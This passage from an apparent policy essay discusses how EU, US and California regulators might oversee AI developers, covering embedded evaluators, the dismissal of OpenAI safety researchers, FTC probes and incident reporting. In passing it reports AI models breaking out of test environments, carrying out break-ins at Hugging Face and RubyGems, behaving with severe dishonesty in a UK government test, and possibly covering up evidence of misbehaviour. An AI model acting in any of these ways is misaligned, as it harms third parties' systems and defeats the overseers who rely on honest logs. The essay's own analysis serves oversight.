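The Office could also re-examine warnings that staff dismissed. In a hypothetical case, reviewers at a company dismiss 2,000 automated flags in a year, and the Office's experts check 50 of them at random and decide that 10 were valid. The share of wrong dismissals is then probably between 10 and 30 percent. Even a small office could manage 50 reviews and compare the result with the next year's or with another developer's. But if it announced fines for a high share, reviewers would have a reason to pass every flag to managers, who would soon stop reading them.

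The Commission has most of the powers it needs. It runs a whistleblower tool and can question a company's staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, set out how providers must give the Commission access to models and how the Commission appoints independent experts. But logs may become less reliable as models improve. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

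Measure 8.3 also has limited legal force because it belongs to a voluntary code. The Office probably couldn't fine a signatory for a poor culture alone. The Office would have to show that the culture led the company to breach a duty in the Act, such as the duty to reduce serious risks. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it never made this promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders can now watch developers at work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently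 within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People who spend months inside a company can notice things that don't appear in its filings, such as who gets interrupted in a meeting about a launch. The nuclear industry's INPO worked on a similar principle, but it could pressure executives through its grades. METR can publish criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it, and it needs the company's permission to stay.

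METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. It concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and poorly framed. But that review examined a document, and reviewers may find it harder to write a critical report about people they work alongside.

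No regulator appears to have ordered these arrangements. They came after the incidents, amid intense attention from politicians and the press, so they can't count as evidence that penalizing one company changes how another behaves. Anthropic announced its programme about a month before OpenAI did, which suggests that developers may copy each other's visible commitments even when no company has been fined.

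### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" in how they handled sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

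Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company that holds dangerous technology needs to protect confidential information, and safety researchers can break reasonable rules. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Its later agreement with METR suggests it doesn't object to METR's involvement in general, though it may also have wanted to repair the damage.

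The dismissals' effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If OpenAI's staff can't tell which conversations with outsiders could get them in trouble, they might speak up less, as Dutch air traffic controllers did after the Schiphol prosecution.

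The AI Office could look into this without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. It could ask OpenAI how many safety concerns staff raised each month before and after 9 October, and how the company handled them. A sharp drop would be a bad sign, though staff might have started using the Commission's whistleblower tool instead. The Code's protection against retaliation may not apply here, because it covers information that workers give to the authorities, and METR is a private organisation.

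### Enforcement in the United States

American authorities have investigated the cooperative companies directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in autumn 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Its subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic expects it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

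The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. This gives companies a reason to be honest, because one that boasts about its safeguards and hides their failures risks a deception case. But the FTC has less to compare with a company's conduct when the company publishes few specific claims, so lawyers could reasonably advise a developer to describe its safety work in vaguer language.

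Private lawsuits give developers another reason to be less open about safety failures. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Even if the suit fails, other developers will have noticed that OpenAI was sued over an incident for which it had publicly taken responsibility.

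So far there is little sign that cooperative developers have stopped disclosing safety failures. In October, after the FTC's investigation had become public, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which described its model's behaviour during a British government test as "a severe form of dishonesty". But the British institute that ran the test had already reported the incident, so Anthropic couldn't really have kept it quiet. The incidents that matter most here are those that only the company knows about, and nobody outside can count them.

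The government had already intervened more forcefully in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Anthropic hadn't yet found its own break-ins, so the order can't have been a punishment for disclosing them. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. If developers come to believe that describing a model's dangers frankly could delay its release, they will have a strong reason to be less frank. Clear public criteria would reduce that fear, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

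California took a gentler approach with SB 53, its law on advanced AI. As signed in 2025, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It exempts those reports from public records requests, protects employees who raise serious concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Confidentiality should encourage honest reports, as it did in Danish aviation. But loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury or meets another of the law's definitions. A break-in like the ones in July, which harmed computers but not people, might not qualify.

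### Scrutiny without losing cooperation

The strongest reason to examine careful developers directly is that they build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, argues that an office with only about 35 enforcement staff should concentrate on these few companies. She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the Office to start more broadly, with problems widespread among all providers, such as safety and security.

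The incidents support Touzet's argument. Fining a small company for ignoring letters would not have revealed to OpenAI that its hacking tests lacked monitoring, or to Anthropic that a contractor's environment was open. Someone had to look inside the companies to find these problems. The EU's independent experts also fear that many incidents go unreported, and the history of RubyGems suggests they are right to worry.

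Regulators can still focus too narrowly on the last disaster. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warns that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover risks to society and fundamental rights. If the Office asks only about escapes from test environments, developers will probably get very good at sealing test environments while other kinds of failure go unnoticed.

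The argument for protecting cooperation is based on what the companies have provided voluntarily. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing advanced models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Cornelißen, although European evaluators had struggled to get such access in July. Detailed disclosure also helps competitors. Anthropic used OpenAI's published account to simulate versions of the Hugging Face incident and test its own models in them. A company that expected a fine for every admission might have published a short statement instead of a 37-page report.

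A confrontation could also provoke political retaliation. After the EU announced an 890-million-euro fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The AI Office risks falling into Parker's compliance trap, especially if it imposes its first large penalty on an American company that had reported its own mistake.

These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the Office can inspect a company closely without punishing it. It can ask hard questions, send experts and re-examine dismissed warnings at every leading developer, while reserving fines for those that give false answers, conceal incidents or fail to make promised fixes. Companies won't welcome close inspection, which takes time and exposes some of their secrets, but a developer that expects a visit anyway has less to lose by being frank.

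The RubyGems attack would be a difficult test of that policy. If OpenAI knew that its models were responsible and chose not to report it, a penalty would punish concealment, and other careful developers would find it hard to dismiss the case as irrelevant to them. If OpenAI hadn't recognised the attack in its records, competitors might conclude from a fine for late reporting that searching old logs is dangerous.
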